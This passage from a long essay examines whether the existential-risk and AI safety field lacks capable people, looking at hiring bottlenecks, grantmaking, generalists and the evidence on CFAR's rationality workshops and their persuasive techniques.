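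Forecasters also predicted AI's effects on the world better than its capabilities. Most expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees there hasn't been one. A person could reasonably trust them a little more on consequences than on capabilities, although a few years of ordinary economic figures are weak evidence about extinction. Todd's results weaken one good reason for staying away, the belief that powerful AI is too distant to be worth anyone's career. They barely affect Thorstad's doubts about the danger and about the usefulness of the work.

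### More useful elsewhere

Someone can accept the whole case for working on existential risk and still be right to do something else. The reason is what economists call comparative advantage. The right choice depends on how much better a person is at one job than another, compared with the other people who could do them.

Suppose an AI safety institute needs a research manager and a health ministry needs someone to run its tuberculosis programme. Amara would do 10 units of good at the institute and 8 at the ministry. Ben would do 9 at the institute and 2 at the ministry. Amara is better at both jobs, but if she takes the institute job and Ben takes the ministry job, the total is 12. If they swap, the total is 17. A recruiter for the institute who considered only which candidate was stronger would hire Amara, and the two would do 5 fewer units of good.

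The answer depends on how much more important the institute's work is. If advocates are right that it matters a hundred times as much as in these figures, Amara would do 1,000 units of good there and Ben 900. The total would then be 1,002 with Amara at the institute and 908 with Ben there. The answer also depends on the institute having only one post. If it could hire both, they would do 19 units of good there even on the original figures, more than if they worked for different employers.

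Comparative advantage is a weak excuse for a talented generalist who believes the strongest claims about existential risk, but a much better one for a specialist. A superb obstetrician might contribute nothing to research on language models, however important that research is, and might even do harm by taking up a mentor's time.

People can also have good reason not to work in the field and still contribute to it. In 2015, when MIRI had more willing researchers than it could pay, a well-paid trader without much talent for mathematics would probably have helped it more by keeping her job and donating.

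Salamon's inference barely allows for such people. Amara may have ample epistemic rationality, competence and caring, and these qualities may be why she chooses the ministry. Her choice is not evidence that such people are scarce or that existential risk should not be a priority. In real life, nobody can give her the figures. The surest way for her to learn how good she would be at the institute's work is to try it for a few months, if someone there will let her.

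## The view that willing people cannot get in

On this view, the existential risk field already attracts plenty of able, caring people but turns most of them away, because it has too few posts and too few managers, mentors and founders to create more. Low pay or a distant office stops some people, and employers often prefer candidates they know. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* calls this an "employment marketplace failure" and doesn't blame the candidates. If that is right, persuading more people to apply would only increase the number turned away, and teaching them to think better would improve the candidates without getting more of them hired. The field would need more organisations that can take people on.

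This would undermine Salamon's inference even if she is right that able people notice the problem unaided. She bases her upper bound on the number of people already working on existential risk, so p is the share of people above the threshold who look for such work, multiplied by the share of those who find it. Suppose 80% of the people above the threshold look, but only one in ten of them succeeds. Then p is 0.08, and a thousand people working on existential risk imply 12,500 above the threshold, of whom 9,000 tried and failed to find such work.

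In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Marais (2026), a freelance web designer, describes trying to move into the field after a video about AI worried her in late 2025. She redesigned one AI safety organisation's events page and another's whole website for free, took a course, went to a conference and treated her paid work as a side project. After six months she had promising leads but no contract. A reader who works in communications replied that if demand for such people were huge, nobody would have to work unpaid for months to get a job.

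### What leaders mean by a shortage of talent

People who run the field's organisations complain of the opposite problem. In February 2026, the organisers of a private summit on existential risk surveyed the leaders and thinkers attending, and 59 agreed to share their answers publicly. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%. When picking up to three areas that should get significantly more resources, they most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% picked technical AI safety research, which came tenth out of 14. Nearly three-quarters also wanted more work on the danger of people using AI to seize power.

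The organisers reported broad agreement that a shortage of talent, not funding, currently limits how much the field can do. They took this from memos that attendees wrote for the summit, not from a survey question, so nobody knows how many agreed. One critic thought the organisers had mostly invited people with similar views, who represented perhaps 30% of the thinking on the subject. The guest list may also have affected what people said about talent, because those who run organisations notice the posts they can't fill, and the applicants they rejected were probably not there.

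Both complaints can be true, because leaders usually use "talent" to mean people who can do a particular job well without much supervision. 80,000 Hours and Benjamin Todd asked 38 leaders of AI safety organisations whom they found hardest to hire (*Survey results*, 2025). The answers included good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. An organisation can therefore have hundreds of machine-learning graduates to choose from and still not find the Mandarin speaker it needs.

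The number of rejections also makes the surplus look larger than it is. Suppose 200 people all apply for the same 100 jobs. Each employer gets 200 applications and hires one person, so only 0.5% of applications succeed, yet half of the applicants get a job. To find out how many able people the field loses, someone would have to follow a group of applicants for a year or two.

### Generalists

In April 2026, Topaz, agucova and Bates argued in *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists* that the field most lacks people who can run programmes, manage staff and start organisations. They based their estimates on running training programmes, hiring, and talking to about 30 senior leaders.

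| | Research | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Fellowships | Over 20 | About 7 |
| Fellows expected in 2026 | 2,000–2,500 | About 300 |
| People already doing the work | A few thousand | A few hundred |
| Qualified applicants for a typical post | Dozens | Often 0–5 |

The first three rows are weaker evidence than they look. Research has about eight times as many fellows as other work, but it also has roughly ten times as many workers, so training places are split in about the same way as jobs. The training places are out of balance only if the field needs a larger share of generalists than it has now.

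The last row is better evidence of that, though it depends on what counts as qualified. Non-research posts often get hundreds of applications, but Topaz and colleagues count applicants as qualified only if they are competent, committed to the mission and already familiar with AI safety. They accept that an accountant or lawyer can usually do without that familiarity, but think a programme manager can't. They were also announcing a new residency for generalists, which gave them a reason to stress the shortage.

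Job adverts partly support them. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) covers three years of AI safety and security posts on 80,000 Hours' job board. Employers asked for research more often than any other skill. It was among the main skills for 43% of all the posts, but for only 8.6% of the 349 leadership posts, while 52% of the leadership posts called for management. The figures leave out posts that employers filled privately, which probably include many of the most senior ones.

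Chris Clay made a similar case in 2025, after finishing a selective fellowship for people not yet at university and then spending six months applying unsuccessfully for the next step. Clay thinks the highly selective research fellowships shape the whole field, because newcomers learn from them that research is the way in, and employers then treat completing one as proof of commitment, even for jobs that involve no research. A good manager from a technology company who discovers AI safety in mid-career may therefore lose a management job to a researcher who was promoted into management. Clay suspects that many people who just miss a research fellowship would be better at government work than the researchers who end up doing it.

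An experienced hiring manager replied that he would pick the researcher of the two, because he could train a researcher to manage people adequately but couldn't give a manager enough technical understanding to set good priorities. This is a sensible reason to want a researcher in charge of a research team, but it is less relevant to running a conference or persuading a minister.

This argument has begun to attract funding. Kairos, one of the two organisations behind the new residency, has raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years of work. It grew from three staff in January 2026 to twelve by late summer, and plans an incubator for new organisations and a shared database where employers can look for candidates. The number of jobs may not keep up with the number of people who want them. Applications to SPAR, Kairos's research training programme, rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six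 months, and it expected to accept well over 500. By Kairos's own conservative count, about 80 people have gone from its programmes into full-time work at core AI safety organisations since 2024. Many SPAR participants are presumably students who don't want a full-time job yet, but some will soon be looking for one.

### Grantmakers

Perhaps 30 to 60 people in the world decide which AI safety projects get grants. One of them, Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving, explained the shortage of grantmakers in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), while advertising for more. He expected his organisation to give about $1 billion to AI work that year. He wrote that each new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that without that hire the money would usually sit in an account. Even so, his teams routinely hire fewer people than they planned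 to.

Scott Alexander sceptically described a pattern in which organisations beg for people, thousands of very smart applicants put in a lot of effort, and the organisations then reject them all. He had stopped urging his friends to apply. Another grantmaker had told him that candidates needed about six years of work experience, which the adverts didn't make clear.

Muehlhauser disagreed about the six years, and named four colleagues whom he had hired during or soon after university. But he added that he can take on only so many beginners before he needs more experienced managers to look after them. A shortage of managers thus becomes a shortage of posts for everyone else, however much money there is. (Another reader pointed out that all four colleagues had been to Harvard or Oxford.)

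Alexander also couldn't see why the money had to wait, since he could immediately name five organisations that could each use another $10 million. Another funder gives millions to such groups on the advice of temporary grantmakers who investigate for a month or two. Muehlhauser answered that some groups want money from other sources, that some extra spending would do good but not enough to meet his standard, and that his staff had no time to investigate the rest. He also wanted most of his new staff to design projects and look for founders, which takes much longer than judging applications. So part of the shortage results from his organisation's standards and strategy. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* explains the hiring difficulty in the same way: funders have high standards for whom they will trust with millions of dollars. (Coefficient Giving is the charity's main funder.)

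### Why employers hire people they know

MATS Research, which runs a prominent research fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They said the problem starts with a shortage of senior researchers. Each can supervise only a few juniors properly, so employers look for people who need hardly any supervision. A bad hire would use up time that nobody can spare, so employers want strong evidence about each candidate, and the best evidence is a recommendation from a trusted colleague who has worked with her. This is reasonable for each employer, but it shuts out good candidates whom nobody in the field has worked with.

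*AI safety is maturing* (2026) draws on seven interviews and one written reply from senior staff, mostly at organisations that build up the field or work on governance. Personal connections were the most common way to fill generalist posts. Managers disagreed about whether commitment or professional skill mattered more, and those who had always worked inside the field found it hard to judge experience from government or industry. In another discussion, someone with more than twenty years in public health said they had heard from several people that former government employees are too rigid for AI safety. But public health workers, like people in AI safety, often have to act on new problems before they have enough information.

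*AI safety is maturing* was written by people trying to enter the field, and it acknowledges that this biased them towards seeing a problem. It also gives reasons to leave things as they are. A hard route into the field may select for people with initiative, and organisations may manage well enough by turning researchers into leaders. One small research organisation had already solved its hiring problem through a referral.

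Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists, explained in a comment on Marais's post why open adverts are difficult. If he puts "senior" in the title, talented young people don't apply. If he asks for someone "highly skilled", he mostly tests how confident people are. Asking acquaintances for names works better, but he recognised that it excludes people outside his circle.

Open competitions also have drawbacks. The experienced career changers mentioned earlier were among a larger group of professionals interviewed while trying to enter AI safety. One person in that group went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post. But employers had some reason for caution, since one found that candidates with impressive operations experience did surprisingly badly when they tried the actual work.

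Established professionals have more to lose from a slow process. A fellowship may require them to leave a good job for three months on low pay, with nothing certain afterwards. One alternative is to choose people by their record, invite them to a short workshop, pay for their move into the field and match them with a co-founder or advisers. Organisers recently tried the first part with champion debaters. A sceptic replied that some obstacles may be useful because they show who is committed, although they also exclude committed people with families to support.

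### A shortage that was supposed to end by 2021

These concerns date back to at least 2018, when Berthet and Bramford interviewed more than twenty people in and around the field for *Bottlenecks and Solutions for the X-Risk Ecosystem*. They named the lack of senior people as the field's central problem, because it left nobody to mentor juniors. They also noticed that hiring and funding relied on networks of trust, which worked against talented newcomers.

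Berthet and Bramford expected the shortage to last no more than three years, and possibly much less, if the field put suitable resources into solving it. Elsewhere in the same summary, they predicted it would last another two to three years, with no condition attached. MATS Research heard about much the same shortage seven years later, so the unconditional forecast was wrong unless the problem went away and came back. The conditional forecast is harder to judge because the field did much less than they had asked for. They wanted the leading organisations to spend a year improving how they attract and keep senior staff. The two of them helped to start a consultancy for this, and 80,000 Hours assigned someone to headhunting full time.

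They may also have underestimated how growth prolongs such a shortage. A field that has grown by 25% a year was a third of its present size five years ago, so even if nobody has left, at most a third of its people can have five years' experience in it. At 50% a year, the figure is 13%. Hiring more beginners lowers that share for several years, so a fast-growing field has to bring in senior people from elsewhere or accept that fairly inexperienced people will manage the newcomers.

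### Starting an organisation instead

Salamon could reply that a highly competent person wouldn't wait for a vacancy. CFAR's description of competence includes starting a business and keeping it running, so someone who has a great deal of it would create a job for herself and probably a few for other people. Muehlhauser wants founders for dozens of projects, including a credible scorecard for AI companies and more auditors to check their work. Five of the experienced professionals in the interviews had already stopped looking for jobs and started building something themselves.

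But a founder needs money, and usually has to persuade a grantmaker to provide it. *What's wrong with grantmaking* points out that a single application requires her to diagnose what the field lacks, design a project to fix it and nominate herself to run it. She might be excellent at running projects but have no idea what the field lacks. *We're building grantmaking.ai* describes most funding opportunities as hidden behind insider networks, and announces a $1 million round of grants of $5,000 to $50,000 each. That would fund between 20 and 200 small projects, but few of the grants could support a team for long.

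Even founders with excellent records depend on a funder having time for them. Catherine Brewer, now a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who left a major AI laboratory to start an organisation. Both had other offers, and she thinks the grant probably wouldn't have happened if her team had moved more slowly.

Visa rules can keep out even very competent people. Someone can found a charity in her own country, but much of the American work is around San Francisco. In a comment on the shortage of generalists, Davidson worried that this concentration makes the field miss good people. Some government posts also require citizenship or a security clearance. Remote work helps, and Kairos hires remotely, but a person who can't travel will find it harder to meet the colleagues whose recommendations employers rely on.

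Dependants make a large difference too. A 24-year-old with $30,000 saved who spends $2,500 a month can go a year without pay. A mother of two with the same savings who spends $6,000 a month can go only five months, less time than Marais had already put in. A career mentor to one of Marais's readers was leaving the field because the mentor had a family and needed an income. Still, at least three of the professionals interviewed had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families.

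According to Muehlhauser, much of Coefficient Giving's success in starting new projects has come from finding people outside its immediate networks, who then built large organisations. These founders evidently had the competence that Salamon's reply requires, yet a grantmaker still had to look for them. They are a better guide to what real people do than an imagined person competent enough to earn the money first, sort out the visa and then found the organisation.

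## Can clear thinking and concern be taught?

Salamon's case for general training depends on a shortage of people with the three traits. It also depends on being able to teach adults to think better about whatever comes up, and ideally to care more.

In her 2016 post, Salamon gave several reasons for thinking that people can learn this. Mathematics students acquire "mathematical maturity", a general ease with proofs and abstractions that carries over from one subject to the next. Programmers usually learn their second language faster than their first, so they must have learned more from the first than its own rules. A short course had also made forecasters more accurate about world events.

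Decent evidence supports the programming example. *The Cognitive Benefits of Learning Computer Programming* (Scherer, Siddiq and Sánchez Viveros, 2019) pooled 105 studies and found that learners gained about 0.75 standard deviations on tasks close to programming and 0.47 on more distant ones, such as mathematics and creative thinking. The evidence on mathematics is weaker. Braithwaite and Shrager (2025) found that people who used more logical reasoning on probability problems also used more of it on geometry problems. A general skill would produce this pattern, but the study involved no training, and some participants may have been more logical since childhood.

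Mathematics and programming also have a great advantage over existential risk because a student soon finds out when she is wrong. Her proof has a hole in it, or her program crashes. Forecasting is a closer comparison.

### An hour of training

American intelligence agencies were badly wrong about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion. They later set up a research division, which ran four years of forecasting tournaments among five university-based teams. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016), by Welton Chang, Philip Tetlock and colleagues, describes what one team, the Good Judgment Project, learned about training. The project randomly assigned some of its volunteers to an online course that took less than an hour. The course taught them, for example, to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates, and to revise their forecasts when news came in.

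The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score. In its simplest form, the score for one forecast is

(p − o)<sup>2</sup>,

where p is the probability the forecaster gave (not the unprompted share of earlier sections), and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Trained forecasters beat untrained ones in every year, by 6% to 11%.

Suppose untrained forecasters average 0.20 and trained ones 0.18. That is roughly the difference between assigning a 55% probability to what ends up happening and assigning 58%. The improvement is small, but excellent for an hour of training. The researchers thought a longer course would achieve more, which is plausible, but they didn't test one. The volunteers had chosen to spend their free time forecasting, and most of their questions had answers within months, unlike questions about extinction.

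The same research division paid for a detective game meant to reduce bias. The player looks for a missing neighbour and makes judgements along the way. The game then shows her where she went wrong, for instance by looking only for evidence that fitted her first theory, and lets her try again. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) compared such games with training videos in two experiments covering six biases. The games cut bias by about 32% or more immediately, and by at least 24% when the researchers retested people at least two months later. The videos cut it by at least 19% both times.

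In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) gave 290 graduate students a training game about bias and hid the test in their coursework, since people who have just played such a game may be on their guard when a psychologist hands them a questionnaire. The students had to solve a business case based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, and their timetables determined whether they did the training before or after the case. Those who trained first were 19% less likely to choose the inferior option that confirmed the initial hypothesis. The students had no reason to connect the case with the game, so this is some of the best evidence that such training works outside the laboratory, though it covers only one decision in one classroom.

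Very few studies have tested whether training people to avoid cognitive biases has lasting effects or carries over to other tasks. For *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021) looked for studies that tested people at least two weeks after training, or on a different kind of task, and found twelve that were good enough. All twelve tested whether the effect lasted, but only one tested whether it carried over to other tasks. They concluded that there was too little evidence to say that such training substantially improves decisions in real life.

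Longer courses in critical thinking have been studied more. *Strategies for Teaching Students to Think Critically* (Abrami, Bernard and colleagues, 2015) pooled 341 results and found an average gain of 0.30 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 62nd percentile. If everyone gained 0.30 standard deviations on a trait, the share of people above the old top-1% mark would rise to about 2.1%. Salamon wants more people near that mark, so a modest course could double their number, provided that excellent thinkers gain as much as average ones. They may gain less, because a course on the basics has little to offer someone who has already worked them out alone.

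### How far a lesson travels

Exercising the mind in general doesn't seem to work. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) combined earlier meta-analyses of memory exercises, video games, music and chess. People got better at what they practised and at similar tasks, but the effect on very different tasks fell to about zero once the researchers allowed for placebo effects and journals' preference for positive results.

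Teaching people a rule that applies in many situations looks more promising. For *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) telephoned students near the start or end of a statistics course and pretended to be running a survey about sport. Students near the end of the course were more likely to mention chance when asked why baseball's best newcomer often does worse in his second year, even though nobody had told them this was a statistics question.

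It was quite easy to recognise, though, and no one prompts a researcher to ask whether her last six years of work were a mistake. None of these trials tested whether people raise such questions for themselves, which is much of what Salamon means by epistemic rationality.

### Four and a half days

CFAR tried to teach it at about sixty retreats of four days or more between 2012 and 2020. *What's going on at CFAR?* reports about 1,900 guests at programmes of at least four and a half days, counting repeat guests each time they came. A standard workshop brought together about 25 guests and a dozen staff and volunteers in a large house, and cost $3,900.

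One class, "Inner Simulator", taught people to ask themselves what they expected to see happen, rather than which statements they agreed with. A woman who says her report will be ready on Friday might picture Friday evening and find that she imagines herself still writing. In "Focused Grit", guests had to spend a timed five minutes trying to solve a problem before they could call it impossible. In the "double crux" method, two people who disagree look for a question whose answer would change both their minds, instead of trading arguments.

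A commenter under Salamon's 2016 post pointed out that people remember more when they spread their practice over weeks than when they learn in one long burst, and that the rationalist community itself recommends spreading it out. Salamon replied that CFAR had spent its first six months trying shorter formats. Guests at residential events said they were much gladder they had come, and they seemed to pick up the way of thinking more deeply. CFAR also followed up with emails, calls and one-to-one sessions. But those ratings measure how much people enjoyed themselves, and Salamon later regretted relying on that sort of evidence.

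Another commenter, alyssavance, asked for examples of problems that CFAR's students had solved, like the equations and eventually theorems that a mathematics teacher could point to. Salamon had plenty of practice problems, such as estimating how many minutes one will spend commuting in a year. For larger problems, she mentioned alumni who were running start-ups or doing research, but said she didn't yet know of any notable discoveries.

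### One year later

CFAR measured some of its effects. In *2015 Longitudinal Study*, Keys compared what participants said about themselves shortly before a workshop and roughly a year after it. Of the 196 people who filled in the first survey, 135 filled in the second. The table shows some of the 24 measures, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Change after about a year | Larger than chance would explain? |
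|---|---|---|
| Using effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | Yes |
| Finding emotions a help instead of a hindrance | 0.41 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with work or study | 0.36 | Yes |
| How often they picked up a useful new technique | 0.34 | Yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | Yes |
| Belief in their ability to meet challenges | 0.16 | Yes |
| Solving a logic puzzle | 0.19 | No |
| Income | 0.05 | No |
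| Conversations about their biases, faults and plans | 0.02 | No |
| Hours worked | −0.10 | No |

Thirteen of the 24 measures showed statistically significant improvement, when chance alone would produce about one. People's answers had changed, but without a control group the study can't show that the workshop was the cause. Keys explained that a proper control group would have meant finding people who wanted to come and keeping them away for a year. CFAR had run a small trial with randomised admissions in 2012 and found gains in self-confidence and emotional stability. But that trial used many measures on few people, which makes chance findings likely.

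Keys had no control group, but he tested other explanations for the gains. Conscientiousness rises with age in people's twenties, but only by about 0.03 a year, an eighth of the increase he found. People who answered after fifteen months had improved no more than people who answered after six, which would be unlikely if the group had been steadily improving anyway. He also kept contacting people from two workshops until 88% had replied. Their average gain matched that of the whole sample, so the people who didn't reply probably didn't distort the results much.

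Nearly all the measures were self-reports, which is a harder problem to address. Keys warned that workshops also teach participants which answers sound good. He worried most about planning for obstacles, which is part of the first row of the table, and finding emotions helpful, which is the second row. Those two rows show the largest effects.

The study provides almost no evidence about accurate beliefs. Keys listed epistemics and impact on the world among the things it did not focus on. Three of its four tests of bias detected none in these participants even before the workshop, so they could not show a reduction. The fourth was a logic puzzle, which 34% of participants solved before the workshop and 43% of a different group solved afterwards. With about sixty people in each group, those figures are consistent with a true change anywhere from an eight-point loss to a 26-point gain. The study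 therefore gives modest support for teaching competence through general training, but it leaves epistemic rationality untested and did not try to measure caring.

### Summer fellows and computer scientists

By 2015 CFAR wanted to show that it could do more than improve people's working lives. That summer it ran the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, which gave three weeks of training to people with mathematical talent who might work on AI safety. MIRI covered the costs and paid CFAR an additional $85,000. MIRI later hired several of the fellows, and its executive director, Nate Soares, was delighted with the programme.

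The hires don't show how much the fellows learned, because the programme set out to identify promising people as well as to develop them. Suppose it took twenty fellows and MIRI hired four. If MIRI would have hired one of those four without the programme, the programme deserves credit for three. But those three, like guests at CFAR's ordinary workshops, may only have needed to meet their future colleagues. To find out, the programme could choose forty applicants who all look good enough, admit twenty by lot, and see what all forty are doing two years later. But an organisation short of researchers won't want to turn away twenty good candidates for an experiment.

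CFAR also planned to score participants before and after training on how useful they could be to the world. It built a measure for this in 2015 and used it for a while, but found it unwieldy, and awkward to apply to people its staff knew.

Open Philanthropy, which funded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), seems to have valued its recruiting at least as much as its teaching. *Center for Applied Rationality General Support* (2016) gives successful "pipeline-building" as a reason for the grant. CFAR's staff wanted to do both. In *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA* (2019), they described doing a lot of recruiting and education for AI alignment research, and said they wouldn't be happy doing only that.

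A series of workshops called AI Risk for Computer Scientists, which ran from 2018 to 2020, combined the two aims. Shlegeris, in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, said they included a variety of material on thinking more effectively. They were also openly used to recruit for MIRI. A former staff member, commenting under *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* (2025), remembers them as part of an extended job interview, and says most or all guests had a technical interview first. Yet about a quarter of the time was spent on Circling, an exercise in which group members talk frankly about how they are experiencing one another. Staff might spend days in personal conversation with someone and then decide fairly quickly, in a meeting, to reject him. The former staff member found this uncomfortable but thinks the staff handled it well on the whole.

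### Internal double crux

Also around 2015, CFAR came to think that one skill might strengthen all three traits. It called this skill a deeper kind of epistemic rationality, which meant getting accurate beliefs into every part of the mind, including the parts that don't use words.

The main technique was internal double crux, in which a person holds both sides of the conversation. For example, someone may say she hates being late but always be late. Part of her may believe the bus takes twenty minutes while another part has noticed it takes thirty-five, or part of her may doubt that being late does any harm. She lets each side speak in turn and looks for where they disagree, until she reaches a view both sides accept. Salamon, in *Comment reply* (2022), says the idea came partly from how mathematicians read a textbook. They check that a proof is sound, find that the theorem still doesn't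 feel true, and argue with themselves until they can see why it must be.

CFAR applied the same method to caring. It supposed that most people already have a part that thinks the world matters and another that is afraid to look, and that the two can learn from each other, so it didn't try to give people new goals. Bengio, before he changed his mind in 2023, sounds like the kind of person this was meant for. The idea is attractive because it would make concern teachable without preaching, but CFAR's evidence for it was informal and anecdotal.

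There is better evidence for plain discussion of an ethical question. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, randomly assigned 1,332 philosophy students to read about and discuss either the ethics of eating meat or charitable giving. Afterwards, 43% of the first group and 29% of the second agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong. Among the students whose campus meal purchases the researchers could trace, the share of purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the first group and didn't change in the second. So a class can change what people do as well as what they say, at least when the change is as small as ordering a different meal, which is much easier than changing careers.

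CFAR featured internal double crux prominently in both the summer programme and the workshops for computer scientists, where many people spent about ninety minutes using it to examine whether the risk from AI is real. Salamon says she kept it there largely because it so often persuaded them to take the risk seriously.

She now thinks that the technique often helped people talk themselves into things. Her main example is a man she calls Bob, who had burnt out badly while working on AI safety. After she took him through the exercise, he happily reported that he was no longer very worried about burning out again. He went back to the work and was badly burnt out again about a year later. The skill was supposed to make people's beliefs more accurate, but in Bob's case the verbal part of his mind overrode the other part, which seems to have had better information. She has several similar stories,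 but they are a handful of cases that she picked herself, and some people who used the technique may have reached true conclusions.

### Why CFAR got less far than it hoped

Bob's story is part of a longer explanation that Salamon offers as a guess. In this account, CFAR kept classes that the staff found convincing and that guests liked and seemed changed by. It gave much less weight to whether the classes helped anyone make lasting progress on a hard real-world problem. Checking for such progress is slow, has unpredictable results, and doesn't make a class more exciting to attend, so an instructor who skips it will have more to show by the end of the month.

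She had hoped that guests' own goals would keep the teaching honest. But they mostly wanted things like a better career or more confidence in public speaking, and for many such goals the quickest way to see progress is to influence other people or oneself. Writing a working program is different, because influencing people doesn't make the code run.

She had also hoped that AI safety would provide the discipline, since people trying to prevent a catastrophe ought to want methods that work. It provided far too little. It might take decades to learn whether a technique had made AI any safer, but she could see by Sunday evening whether it had made people more likely to work on AI safety or to defer to MIRI. So the results she could see shaped what she taught, although she sincerely believed that she was helping people to think and not pushing them to a conclusion. If an exercise's persuasiveness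 is unrelated to how much it improves thinking, a teacher who keeps the most persuasive quarter of her exercises ends up with a course no better at improving thinking than the one she started with.

There were exceptions. The programmes that supported MIRI's research sometimes gave quicker feedback, and one technique, for noticing when a question is slightly the wrong one, did help with actual research. But at the workshops for computer scientists she wanted to impress the guests, which is normal for a recruiter but a strange way to teach people to think for themselves. Much of MIRI's research was secret, so she hoped guests would judge it by the quality of thinking they saw around them. She avoided asking ignorant questions about neural networks, often kept quiet when she disagreed with MIRI, and chose classes partly to make the staff look competent.

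She also describes a difficulty that any teacher of thinking would face. People who change how their minds work will later use those changed minds to judge whether the change was good. For example, some children of angry parents decide never to be angry, and take many years to notice what they lost.

One reply to Salamon gives an example of how a good lesson can do harm. People tend to underestimate how long projects will take and to undervalue future rewards. Suppose a course will take a student 20 hours and save her 30 hours later. She expects it to take 10 hours and values the reward at 15, so she signs up, which is the right decision. If she learns to estimate time accurately but still undervalues the reward, she compares 20 hours with 15 and wrongly decides not to take the course.

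The person who gave this example thinks CFAR got quite far despite everything, and praises its teaching and its efforts to be honest. Salamon agrees that it did some good, crediting it with several useful classes, with helping many people meet, and with workshops after which participants were often more reflective for at least a few days and sometimes for months. Another reply suggests that finding people with the right starting qualities may have mattered most, and that there were few of them. It adds that training may take ten years to show results. Nobody can rule that out yet, but a teacher who has to wait that long can do little to improve her course in the meantime.

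### The workshops since 2025

CFAR was largely inactive after 2020, apart from four workshops in the Czech Republic in 2022. In November 2025 it held its first mainline workshop since then, according to *November 2025 Workshop Pilot Program* (CFAR, 2025). It ran another in January 2026, and *Upcoming CFAR Workshop* (Kingsley and pregreene, 2026) announced a third for the end of September. About two-thirds of the material is old. The price now depends on income and is mostly between $2,000 and $5,000. The instructors all work very part-time because many of their full-time predecessors burned out.

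CFAR's purpose has changed more than its classes. In *What's going on at CFAR?*, Salamon writes that CFAR no longer tries to recruit people to AI safety or persuade them of anything about it. In the old days, she was constantly frightened about AI and valued guests mainly for what they might do about it or whether they might donate. She paid too little attention to people who knew things that CFAR didn't. Many guests came expecting experts to improve them. She now worries that people who get used to changing their minds on someone else's say-so, for the sake of a distant benefit, will be vulnerable to cults.

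Her other reason is that people learn more when they act on their own judgment. A chess player who chooses her own moves soon finds out what was wrong with her ideas. If she plays the moves a friend recommends, she may lose just as often and learn much less. So Salamon wants guests to try a technique only if it makes sense to them, and to keep using it only if they can see that it helps them.

This may well make for better teaching, but CFAR, which started this argument, no longer promises to supply the people whom recruiters can't find. It counts a guest who leaves with clearer ideas about her bakery as a success. It has also given up its old appeal to donors worried about AI. CFAR fell short of its latest fundraising target, and Salamon has said that if the new approach can't pay its way, she would rather close than go back to the old one.

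Some of Salamon's former colleagues wish she hadn't reopened CFAR. Duncan Sabien, CFAR's former curriculum director and the writer of its handbook, commented under *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* that he would strongly discourage his friends and family from going. He says he saw some staff members put their own aims ahead of guests' interests, often without telling them, and he doesn't trust assurances that this has stopped. He gave few details, citing constraints he would prefer not to have. Salamon denies the charge, saying she felt a duty of care towards guests throughout and generally told them when she had an aim such as recruiting. She does regret the effect on how people thought as a group. Another commenter agreed about that effect, and thought CFAR had often helped people but had also, not infrequently, damaged their thinking.

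Others asked about mental illness. Salamon knew of two people, out of about 1,800, who had a manic or psychotic episode during or soon after a workshop, and of another who had one after CFAR accepted them but before they could attend. These numbers are far too small to show whether the workshops raise the risk. CFAR now advises people with a history of mania or psychosis not to attend, or at least to talk to a psychiatrist first.

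Sabien accepts that more than 95% of guests had no trouble of the kind he describes. The follow-up study can't show how the rest fared, because the average can improve even if a few people get worse, and Keys himself expected anyone who had got worse to be especially unlikely to fill in the second survey.

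## Established experts or trained newcomers

A field that wants more researchers can recruit established experts from other subjects or train newcomers. Yudkowsky doubted that geniuses from other fields would do great work on alignment even for $5 million each. He was guessing about one subject, but others have measured what usually happens when researchers change subjects.

### What experts lose by moving

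For *The pivot penalty in research*, which Nature published in 2025, Ryan Hill, Yian Yin and colleagues analysed about 26 million scientific papers and 1.7 million American patents. They compared the journals each paper cited with the journals its author had cited in earlier work. Suppose a researcher used to cite journals A and B equally, and her new paper cites B and C equally. If each set of citations is a vector, the size of her move is

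1 − the cosine of the angle between the two vectors,

which here is 0.5. It would be 0 if she cited the same journals in the same proportions as before, and 1 if she cited none of the old ones.

Of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work, 7.4% were among the most cited 5% in their field and year, compared with 2.2% of the papers furthest from it. Hill and colleagues called this drop the pivot penalty. They found it in patents and across nearly all of science, and it has grown over the past five decades. Researchers who choose to move may already have been doing badly, so the team also studied unexpected events that pushed people out of a subject or pulled them into one, and still found the penalty.

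COVID-19 was one of those events, and the closest to what recruiters for existential risk hope for, because many scientists turned to one urgent problem at once. Everyone who wrote about COVID benefited from the many citations such papers attracted, but authors whose earlier work was far from the topic still did worse than those whose work had been close to it. Little else reduced the penalty, which affected junior and senior researchers regardless of their funding or how they collaborated.

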